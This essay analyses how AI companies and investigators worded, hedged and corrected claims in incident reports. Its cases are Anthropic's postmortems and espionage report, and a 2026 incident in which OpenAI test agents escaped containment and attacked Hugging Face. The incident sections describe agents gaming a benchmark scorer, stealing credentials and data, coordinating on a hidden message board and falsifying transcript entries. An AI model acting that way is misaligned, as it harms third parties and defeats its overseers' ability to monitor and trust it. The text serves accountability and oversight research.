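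Gu and colleagues also built a system of AI agents that compares a faulty program with a trusted one step by step. It identified the cause on the first attempt in 80% of cases, for about $30 each. The system needs a correct program to compare against and covers only some types of fault. Still, at that price companies can't easily argue that checking a suspected cause is too expensive.

### "We never reduce model quality"

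Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately made Claude worse to save computing power. Anthropic flatly denied this in its postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It added that the problems users reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone".

Anthropic's managers could know whether the company had a deliberate policy, and their denial may well be true. To check the denial, an outsider would need records of which model and settings Anthropic used at busy and quiet times, or an auditor who had seen them. The compiler code doesn't support the denial, since a company could have both a real bug and a secret policy.

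"Alone" is a much bigger claim, because it means that Anthropic could account for every problem people had reported. But the company had just explained that its tests missed the bugs and that its engineers couldn't read most conversations. Since it had failed to notice three bugs for weeks, it couldn't rule out a fourth. Some of the complaints probably also came from ordinary variation, since Claude sometimes gives bad answers even when everything works. "We found three bugs that explain many of the reports, and no others so far" would have fitted the evidence better.

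The wording of the denial also varied. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it never "intentionally" degrades quality because of demand "or other factors". The 17 September version dropped "intentionally" but listed only demand, time of day and server load. Deliberately degrading quality for some other reason would contradict the first denial but not the second.

The difference became important in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company had lowered the default setting to "medium effort" in early March. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists a change to reasoning effort first among the three causes. In the postmortem, Anthropic again stated that "We never intentionally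 degrade our models". This can be literally true if "model" means the trained system, which had not changed. Customers who got worse code because of a setting Anthropic had chosen would probably read the sentence differently.

### "High confidence" in a Chinese state-sponsored group

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. In the summary on its website, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company assessed "with high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report, which has the same title, calls them "a Chinese state-sponsored group" but omits the confidence label and gives no evidence for the attribution.

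The longer document omits the label, even though specialists would read that version and were the most likely to want the reasoning behind it. Anthropic also gave no likelihood, which US intelligence rules treat as separate from confidence, so news outlets had to guess. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* put "highly likely" in quotation marks, which turned a rating of the evidence into a probability.

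Some of the evidence came out in an interview. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described it for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- Its targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
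- It mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.
- It appeared to be inactive during a Chinese holiday.

Klein added that he could not disclose everything. The overlap with earlier hackers could be strong evidence, depending on details he didn't give, such as whether other groups could have rented the same servers. The working hours are weak evidence because Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone. The holiday is more specific to China, although a group that wanted to look Chinese could easily have taken the day off.

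The attribution also combines two inferences. The hours and the holiday suggest where the hackers were, and the choice of targets suggests who they worked for. The whole claim can't be more probable than the weaker inference, and readers can't tell from a single label which one that is.

The hackers' choice of model is some evidence against the attribution to a Chinese state group. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group would more naturally have used a private model, since a large American company was likely to detect it. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted attention, as a message to Washington. This could be right, but if secrecy and publicity would both fit a Chinese state operation, neither is evidence for one, which makes the attribution harder to test.

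### Publishing the evidence or keeping it private

Critics objected that Anthropic had published nothing they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack (such as server addresses) that other organisations can look for in their own records. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. The Stack quotes a security consultant who found no hint of what the attribution was based on.

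Anthropic could have answered either of these complaints without answering the other. Indicators would help possible victims find out whether the same attackers had reached them, and would help confirm that the campaign happened. They would support the link to China only if somebody could connect them to earlier Chinese operations.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. One called the report "a marketing stunt", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules that favor them. Anthropic benefits if people consider AI powerful and its safety team vigilant, and LeCun worked for a competitor. These interests are reasons to ask for evidence, but they don't show whether the attribution is wrong.

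Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to make them public. There are reasonable grounds for withholding them, since attackers who learn which traces gave them away can avoid leaving them next time, and details of an intrusion may identify a victim. Private sharing also means that some outsiders with relevant knowledge could have challenged the company.

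However, Anthropic had already banned the group's accounts, so the attackers knew somebody had noticed them. Private sharing also leaves out organisations that have no agreement with Anthropic. Secrecy can't explain why the report omitted the kinds of evidence that Klein described to a journalist. Anthropic could have printed those few sentences next to the label. It could also have named an outside organisation that had seen the private evidence and agreed with the conclusion.

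Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for more about what Claude had done. She was right to ask, because the report's claims about autonomy are as hard to check as its attribution. The full report puts Claude's share at 80–90% of "tactical" work, but the summary puts it at 80–90% of "the campaign". Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. That effort ought to count as part of the campaign, but the tactical figure leaves it out.

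Anthropic also wrote that its investigation had "validated" a handful of successful intrusions, without explaining how. The method matters because, according to the full report, Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes invented data, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work. Claude's logged claims of success are therefore poor evidence of an intrusion. Confirmation from the victim would be far better, and Anthropic could have mentioned it without naming anyone.

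### A mistake about speed

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had claimed that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The new version reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The difference is large: 3,000 requests would take about a second at the speed first claimed, but almost 17 minutes at three requests per second.

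Anthropic handled the correction well in some respects. It published the correction quickly and included the date. It also quoted the wrong words beside the right ones, which Microsoft had not done in its correction about the signing key. But Anthropic didn't say how the error had happened or whether it had reconsidered the argument that depended on the number.

That argument became weaker. Hackers have long used ordinary programs that send several requests per second. The summary still describes the speed as "simply impossible" for human hackers to match, which is probably true of people typing by hand. The full report still says the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". A high request rate shows that software was sending the requests, but it doesn't establish how much a person was directing that software. The times at which people approved Claude's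 work would be better evidence of that.

The claim about speed should have been one of the easiest in the report to verify, since Anthropic had the request records. The report stated the speed without a hedge or confidence label, and the figure was wrong by a factor of hundreds or more.

### Could an outsider tell which claims were verified?

The table takes two important claims from each case.

| Claim | How the company worded it | What an outsider could check |
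|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | As fact | Conversations that users had saved |
| Several training changes together weakened the main reward signal | "We believe" | Nothing without OpenAI's training records |
| A compiler bug could remove the likeliest token | As fact | The published code |
| Bugs alone caused the problems that Claude's users reported | As fact | Nothing that would rule out other causes |
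| A Chinese state-sponsored group ran the espionage campaign | "High confidence" in the summary, as fact in the full report | Nothing in either document |
| Claude often made several requests per second | As fact, after a correction | Nothing without Anthropic's request records |

OpenAI hedged most of the inferences in its May post, so readers could usually recognise them, but not whether OpenAI had tested any. Anthropic's September postmortem gave outsiders something they could test, but it used the same confident tone for the compiler bug and for the claim that nothing else was wrong. The espionage report stated its confidence worst of the three. Its only formal confidence label was on a claim whose evidence was missing, and an unlabelled number that looked as if it came straight from a log turned out to be false.

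Companies can nearly always name the records behind a claim, even when they can't publish them. For example, the sentence "According to our request logs, Claude sent up to N requests per second" would have revealed nothing useful to the attackers.

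## What Hugging Face and OpenAI said about the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The AI agents in the test were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack it. Between 11 and 13 July they took credentials, private data and source code.

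Both companies published several accounts of the intrusion over the next six weeks. They hedged many of their claims well, but some claims changed between documents without anyone pointing it out. The independent investigators also didn't examine the claim about who at OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, which matters most for the company's responsibility.

### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It wrote that an AI agent system had got into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It didn't know which model was behind the attack, and it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

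OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion. In its August technical report, OpenAI describes contacting Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

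These matches are some of the best evidence in the public record. Each company had its own logs, and both sets pointed to the same credentials, server and account, which established the link more firmly than either company could have alone.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the attack, and called its findings preliminary. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI didn't say how much it had relied on Hugging Face's answer about the credentials to connect the activity to Hugging Face. It explained this in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison (2026) turned the talk into a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

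According to Fortune (2026), AI executives were demanding more details by 24 July, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 27 July Hugging Face published a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attacker, with contributions from OpenAI. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the reconstruction's summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI updated its own notice on 28 and 29 July.

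Three more documents appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published two of them, the technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The third was an outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board the agents had improvised inside one of OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

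### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve data, called a flag, that proves it succeeded.

In the reconstruction that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face marked its explanation of the motive as an inference. It wrote that, "as far as we were able to infer", the agent had worked out that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face believed that "the entire intrusion" was an attempt to steal those solutions rather than solve the tasks.

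The hedges suited the evidence. Hugging Face's summary describes recovered commands and other logged actions, which show what the agents did but not the reasoning they wrote beforehand. The word "entire" was harder to justify, because such logs can't show that hundreds of agents shared one purpose. The summary also refers to "the agent" in the singular, so readers could easily have imagined one attacker with one plan.

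OpenAI had access to the agents' reasoning, but it was overconfident in its July notice. One day after connecting the two incidents, it stated as fact that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. It then wrote that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

Wijk and colleagues later judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. They used an AI model to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They warn that the classifications may contain errors and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 showed some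 interest in solutions or other agents' attempts.

According to OpenAI's own summary, most of the agents already had the correct flag, because they had found a way to work it out without solving the task. This supports the investigators' view better than the percentages do, since an agent that already has the answer has less reason to steal it. The agents kept going because they had read about the benchmark online and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so they had no need to attack Hugging Face.

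Stolen solutions could still have been useful to some agents, since a solution that used the intended weakness would have passed the imagined check. Under both explanations, the agents were also trying to cheat. Apart from their written reasoning, there is good evidence for this in the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% of which were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A careful report could therefore state two levels of likelihood, for example that the agents were almost certainly trying to cheat and that they probably cared more about the scorer than the solutions.

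OpenAI's two August documents explain the attack differently. In the technical report, OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions, much as it had in July. In the summary, OpenAI calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" but adds that many agents continued attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. People who read only the technical report, which is longer and seems more authoritative, would miss this second explanation.

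All of these claims about motive are inferences, and the investigators' version conflicts with OpenAI's July account. Reasoning that an agent wrote before acting is better evidence of its motive than an explanation it gave afterwards. But the experiments with hints showed that such reasoning can be incomplete, so reading more transcripts can't verify a motive.

It is also unclear whether the agents were right that Hugging Face held solutions to the benchmark. OpenAI wrote that the agents inferred that Hugging Face "potentially" hosted solutions, while Fortune (2026) reported the same day that they had "correctly surmised" that it did. In its reconstruction, Hugging Face identified five customer datasets the agents had accessed whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmark's challenges and solutions. This gives Fortune's version some support, but it doesn't prove that the files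 contained working solutions.

### Which models took part

On 16 July Hugging Face said it didn't know which model the attacker had used. It said the model could have been either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download, and that in either case no usage policy bound the attacker.

The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models, which the company was running with reduced safeguards. Neither of the two possibilities Hugging Face had given was right. It had admitted that it didn't know the answer and then narrowed the possibilities without evidence. A list of explanations should normally leave some probability for one that nobody has thought of.

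The same notice stated as fact that an AI system had driven the attack "end to end". Hugging Face's logs contained thousands of automated actions, which showed that software was at work but could hardly rule out a person choosing the targets. OpenAI's records later supported the claim, and it proved right, but on 16 July it was an inference and should have been worded as one.

OpenAI's notice of 21 July described the models involved as "including" GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and "an even more capable pre-release model". That wording left open whether there were others. By August OpenAI was more definite. A heading in its technical report reads "Two models were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion", and the text calls Sol "the other model involved". OpenAI doesn't explain how it ruled out other models.

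OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, based on several different models. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased model and about 5% on Sol, but they could not rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI gave them transcripts from only those two models, so they could have detected a third only indirectly, for instance by finding messages that none of the agents in the transcripts had written.

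OpenAI was in a better position to know than Hugging Face, since it should have records of which model each agent ran on. "Two models" may therefore be a verified fact. A sentence like "We matched every agent that connected to Hugging Face to one of these two models" would have shown that. Without it, readers can't tell whether OpenAI stated the claim without Hugging Face's hedge because it had better evidence or because it was less cautious.

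The number of models involved also depends on where the incident ends. The technical report describes a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. On 19 July, the third model's agents got into OpenAI's own systems using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI treats this as separate from the attack on Hugging Face, so "two models" can be correct for the intrusion but not for everything in the report. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, that OpenAI had earlier said Astra was not involved. This can also be true, since OpenAI describes the third model as distinct from Astra, but readers of that statement would probably not have expected a closely related model to appear in the report.

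### What the searches for harm could have found

In its first notice, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets and called its software supply chain "verified clean". It didn't describe how it had searched or what the verification involved. It was more careful about customer data, saying only that the assessment wasn't finished.

The reconstruction of 27 July made a stronger claim. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, "the only customer content accessed" was the five datasets, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. Hugging Face had dropped the phrase "no evidence", but it had reason to keep it, because "only" is a claim about everything the agents did and its record of their actions was incomplete. According to the same summary, the 17,600 actions are the ones that Hugging Face was "able to recover".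 It had retrieved "some of the agent logs" from an outside machine that the agents were using, and could decipher "most" of the encrypted material.

Hugging Face also had its own platform logs, which could have filled many of the gaps, depending on how it used them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that each set of logs lacks any record of a given theft. If investigators search both sets separately, and the gaps are unrelated, the chance that they miss the theft is 1%. But if they use the platform logs only to confirm actions they already found in the agents' logs, the chance stays at 10%. Hugging Face wrote that it had correlated the recovered actions with its platform logs, which doesn't show whether it also searched those logs for thefts missing from the agents' logs.

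OpenAI's technical report shows that some agents reached Hugging Face by routes that did not go through the machine whose logs Hugging Face had recovered, so the figure of 17,600 is best read as a minimum.

Dubach points out that the count of five datasets covers only customer content, and that the agents also reached an internal database, credentials and source code. Hugging Face accurately reported finding no unauthorised software that had shipped to users, but Dubach warns that this does not mean the agents were unable to change anything. OpenAI's technical report confirms that they modified a private code repository and proposed a change to it, although the change never reached production.

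OpenAI adds that agents copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face. The technical report doesn't address whether anyone else downloaded the data while it was there, which the data's owners would want to know.

OpenAI's negative findings about other systems vary a lot in quality:

- The intrusion "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data". OpenAI states this flatly and doesn't describe the search behind it.
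- The agents planted a file in OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI "found no evidence" that any other job ran it. This usefully separates what OpenAI confirmed from what it looked for and didn't find.
- The agents took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its platform was not compromised, so readers know who made the claim, and Modal is the party most likely to have the relevant logs.
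- In its update of 28 July, OpenAI had found no other activity of similar severity "based on our review to date". The date tells readers that the search was still going on.

None of these statements gives the chance that the search would have found a problem if there had been one. The agents could also have changed the evidence. They had administrator access to parts of OpenAI's systems by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board for investigators on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents materially altered the board's records, but can't rule it out. Investigators who base a negative finding on records that an intruder could have changed should state whether there was another copy the intruder couldn't reach.

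### Who knew about the message board

The agents' message board was at the centre of the incident, because it let them share discoveries and stolen credentials. If OpenAI had understood it earlier, it might have stopped the tests before the attack. The technical report gives these dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
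| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and identify the board, and on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigate an outage and find that somebody has gained administrator control of the system hosting the board |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after rebuilding that system |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |

OpenAI then writes that the board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. This is compatible with the dates, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI didn't know about the board. One team had seen it more than five weeks before the outage, and responders had identified it a week before.

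"Not apparent" could mean that nobody told the leaders, that somebody told them and they didn't see why it mattered, or that the information was in a report they hadn't read. Each possibility would place responsibility somewhere different. OpenAI doesn't identify the leaders by name or job title.

The sentence is also a negative finding, but about what people knew rather than about a computer system. Investigators could check it by finding out who received the 27 June alert, reading the messages that followed and interviewing the people involved. OpenAI doesn't mention any such evidence, and says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to early signs.

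OpenAI's summary, which most people will probably read instead of the technical report, leaves out the 27 June alert. It mentions only the team that saw the board in late May and the leaders who were unaware of it in July. This makes it look as though one team noticed something odd and the news got lost. The technical report shows that incident responders had found the board and let the tests continue.

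The summary is franker in another respect, because OpenAI writes there that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas in the technical report it writes that they "could have". With "should", OpenAI admits that it failed to respond earlier, rather than only that an earlier response was possible. It published both versions on the same day, so anyone deciding who was responsible would want to know which one it stands by.

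The outside investigators can't settle the matter, because they had agreed with OpenAI that its response was outside the scope of their work. Wijk and colleagues report that several researchers told them these models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. But the interviews began in late July, so the researchers may have learned this from the investigation itself. Their comments are evidence of what the models did in May, but they don't show whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it at the time.

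The sightings in May and June are fairly credible because they embarrass OpenAI. What the leaders knew is much less certain. If the evidence supported it, OpenAI could have written something like this:

> Our on-call responders identified the message board on 27 June and advised that the tests could continue. The people who led the response on 5 July have told us they did not know about the board. We have not yet checked this against the alert records and their messages.

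### Which changes readers could see

OpenAI handled the updates to its July notice well. It put them, dated, above the original text and left that text unchanged, so readers can compare the two. On 28 July it explained that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Someone who follows a quotation to the original paragraph could still miss the correction, so a short note beside the original phrase would have helped.

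Hugging Face's first notice has no such updates. A copy from November 2026 still describes the model as unknown, four months after OpenAI identified it. A dated link to the later reconstruction would have updated the notice while preserving a useful record of what Hugging Face knew on 16 July.

Hugging Face revised the reconstruction. According to Dubach, it first corrected the duration to say that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. On 30 July it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test and, in the same edit, replaced a stronger claim about answer keys with the more cautious wording about an apparent connection. Schneier's post of 3 August quotes the cautious version.

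Dubach argues that these revisions would be a failure only if they were made silently. That is right, but readers also need the old wording, as they did with Microsoft's correction about the signing key. Dubach doesn't quote the original claim about answer keys, so readers of the post can't judge how far Hugging Face backed away from it.

Changes are even harder to notice when a company publishes a new document instead of editing an old one. OpenAI's technical report doesn't list the earlier statements it replaces, so readers have to compare the documents themselves.

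| Claim | In July | On 26 August | Could readers see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | OpenAI: "all evidence suggests" the models wanted a solution | OpenAI's summary adds the scorer, and the investigators put it first | Only by comparing documents |
| Models | OpenAI: a combination "including" two models | OpenAI: two models. Investigators: others not ruled out | OpenAI explained "pre-release" but not the move from "including" to "two" |
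| Customer content | Hugging Face: still assessing, then only five datasets | OpenAI adds that agents copied some private data into public datasets | Partly, since Hugging Face's edit of 30 July dealt only with how it described the five datasets |
| Knowledge of the board | OpenAI's notice doesn't mention the board | A team saw it in May and responders in June, but leaders were unaware in July | There was no earlier claim to compare |

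Dubach proposes four labels for claims about the incident. A claim is "confirmed" if named evidence supports it, "assessed" if it is a named source's interpretation of stated evidence, "unknown" if the investigation has no answer yet, and "corrected" if a later, dated statement has changed it. The first three would have worked well here. The link between OpenAI's agents and the intrusion was confirmed, the agents' motive was assessed, and the model's identity was unknown on 16 July.

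Unlike the other labels, "corrected" describes a claim's history rather than the evidence for it. Hugging Face's description of the five datasets has been corrected, but it is still an assessment based on names and files. The scheme also has no label for disputed claims, so it would not show that OpenAI and the investigators disagree about motive. A company could use the first three labels, add "disputed", and keep a separate dated list of corrections. OpenAI's list could have quoted July's "all evidence suggests" claim about motive, given the new explanation beside it, and named the transcripts that led the company to revise its view.

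## How METR and Redwood Research graded their own findings

Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the July 2026 intrusion, were unusually frank about the faults in their evidence. They explained how they got most of their numbers, which claims they took on trust from OpenAI, and where they had changed their minds. But they used no formal scale for likelihood or confidence, so readers have to judge for themselves which findings are solid.

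### Three people, six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR as a contractor. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

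OpenAI set the scope, which was seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI had itself requested the question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and so does Greenblatt's summary on Redwood's website. According to the full report, virtually all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later, but OpenAI had allowed them to look at the earlier days too. The summary confuses the period they were allowed to study with the period they had data on.

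OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. It had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. At the top of the report, the investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This is good practice because readers can't judge the importance of text they can't see.

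The data improved because the investigators measured how incomplete it was. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, but they could find only three of the agents that had written those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to an agent in their collection.

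METR and Redwood Research concluded that these agents produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. A result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95%, so the wording is slightly stronger than the sample supports. Still, few companies give any figure for how much their search could have missed. The test can't detect agents that joined the attack without posting on the main board.

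### Hedges that name a source

Wijk and colleagues use a few phrases again and again, and most of them show where a claim came from:

- **"We estimate"** introduces a result of their own analysis, often with the method in an appendix.
- **"Our understanding is"** usually introduces something they had learned or pieced together but had not checked carefully.
- **"OpenAI stated"** or **"OpenAI attested"** means that the company vouches for the claim. For example, OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators added that they had noticed no evidence to the contrary.
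- **"We cannot rule out"** introduces a possibility that their evidence left open.

They also distinguish exact quotations from paraphrases. OpenAI allowed them to print only thirty exact excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained over a hundred. They paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning they weren't sure of. One example is `{I'll tell the board that I <solved this problem>, this will help my peers}`. In one case they left out a paraphrase because it would have given "a false sense of precision".

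Some footnotes record beliefs that METR and Redwood Research later corrected. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, meant a phase of a large project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one consistent agent, until they had enough transcripts to trace the messages. These notes help readers judge the remaining claims because they show how easily people studying the material full time misread it.

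Readers often learn more from these phrases than from Anthropic's "high confidence" in its attribution of the 2025 espionage campaign, because the phrases make clear who did the checking. But they are much worse at conveying likelihood. The investigators "cannot rule out" that other models made a small contribution to the attack, that agents altered the message board, or that one of their own AI analysts lied to them. These possibilities could have very different probabilities, but the investigators added that they thought it "unlikely" only for the message board. "Cannot rule out" has the same weakness as "possible", which Kent kept off his scale.

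Some warnings also appear far from the numbers they apply to, so readers can miss them. One table in the main text counts 351 messages that agents had set up to report on the benchmark's scorer. In an appendix about forty pages later, the investigators write that they expect most of the 351 to be false positives.

### What 9 out of 30 can show

One agent assigned a lot of work to others on the board. To estimate its influence, the investigators read the transcripts of 30 randomly chosen agents. Nine of them had received assignments that could be traced to that first agent, sometimes through several others.

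That is 30% of the sample, but the true share among all the agents could be quite different. A common way to calculate the uncertainty, called the Wilson interval, keeps every possible true share *p* that is close enough to the observed 30%:

|0.30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 30)

The square root is the typical chance error in a sample of 30, and the factor 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The inequality holds for *p* from about 17% to 48%, so the coordinator's assignments could have reached between 200 and 575 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board. If the investigators had checked 120 transcripts and found the same 30%, the interval would have narrowed to about 23–39%.

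The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in deciding whether an assignment led back to the coordinator. Suppose whoever did the tracing wrongly counted a fifth of the unconnected agents as connected. Then a true share of 12.5% would produce the observed 30% (0.125 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.30), and the interval would exclude the true share.

This calculation is possible because Wijk and colleagues printed the raw count, "9" out of "30", and not only a percentage. They also estimated that the coordinator itself sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Both figures can be right, since an agent can reach many others by giving orders to a few that pass them on. But "30% of agents took orders from one leader" would be a poor summary of either figure.

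### Records that the agents had falsified

The investigators found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%. As far as the investigators could tell, the false entries were meant to fool the benchmark's automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators were using the same transcripts as evidence of what the agents had done.

This is a serious problem for the idea of a verified fact. When the invented kitchen shop checks its database log, it assumes the agent couldn't freely write to that log. Similarly, an airline pilot can't normally rewrite the flight recorder during a flight. If an agent can change the record of its own actions, checking a claim against that record may only confirm what the agent put there.

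Wijk and colleagues think the damage to their findings was limited. Every falsified entry they found came from a small test and was easy to spot. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, though they acknowledge that a very successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript. Their main argument is that falsification that hides itself is far more sophisticated than the crude tests they saw. If agents had become capable of it, the investigators would expect to see some attempts of intermediate quality too.

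This argument is reasonable, and it is stronger because the agents shared their methods on a board the investigators could read. It would be weaker for an agent that worked alone. The investigators admit that they didn't search the board thoroughly for reports of success, and that their search of the transcripts missed some falsified entries they later found by other means, so the figure of 96 is probably too low.

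The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry. Most transcripts are extremely long, so the share of entries that are false must be far smaller. Some findings also rely less on the transcripts than others, since the number of messages comes from the copy of the board and Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack.

The investigators nearly missed the problem. One early search for deception covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7% of transcripts contain false entries, a random sample of 10 would include none of them about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰), and a sample of 30 about 11% of the time. The investigators found the falsified entries on a third visit that wasn't originally planned. After the first two visits, they could have truthfully reported finding no falsified records.

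METR drew a practical conclusion in October 2026, arguing that companies should treat the tools that record what agents do as "security-critical infrastructure".

### AI analysts that made mistakes

The three investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to several million tokens. Even at only a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed over 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages.

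Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. In the first test of completeness, the AI search traced 3 of the 15 messages about the attack to their writers. OpenAI traced 6 when it searched the same transcripts in more detail, so the first search had missed at least half of the messages that could be traced.

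The investigators expect there are other errors they haven't caught. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less confident in this investigation than they would be if the incident had been simpler. But they also write that doing the work without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

Semafor was harsher. It treated the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people will have plenty of AI on their side if other AI systems turn against them, and judged that the idea "came up short". That seems too strong. The checking of the AI analysts' work did fall short, but the analysts helped find the falsified records and let three people understand a week of activity by over a thousand agents.

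The investigators did such checking on their estimates of when each action happened. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test these estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with the estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. They warned that this test favours stretches with many known times, and that the worst estimate was about nine hours off. They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, which agreed well with their own estimates.

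METR and Redwood Research ran no comparable test on their AI classification of 100 agents' motives, and they had no time to inspect the results carefully. A small human check would have helped a lot, and it would not have required reading 1,300 transcripts. If a person had relabelled 50 cases and disagreed with the AI on 5, readers would know that the error rate was probably between 4% and 21%.

### One model on both sides

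About 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis.

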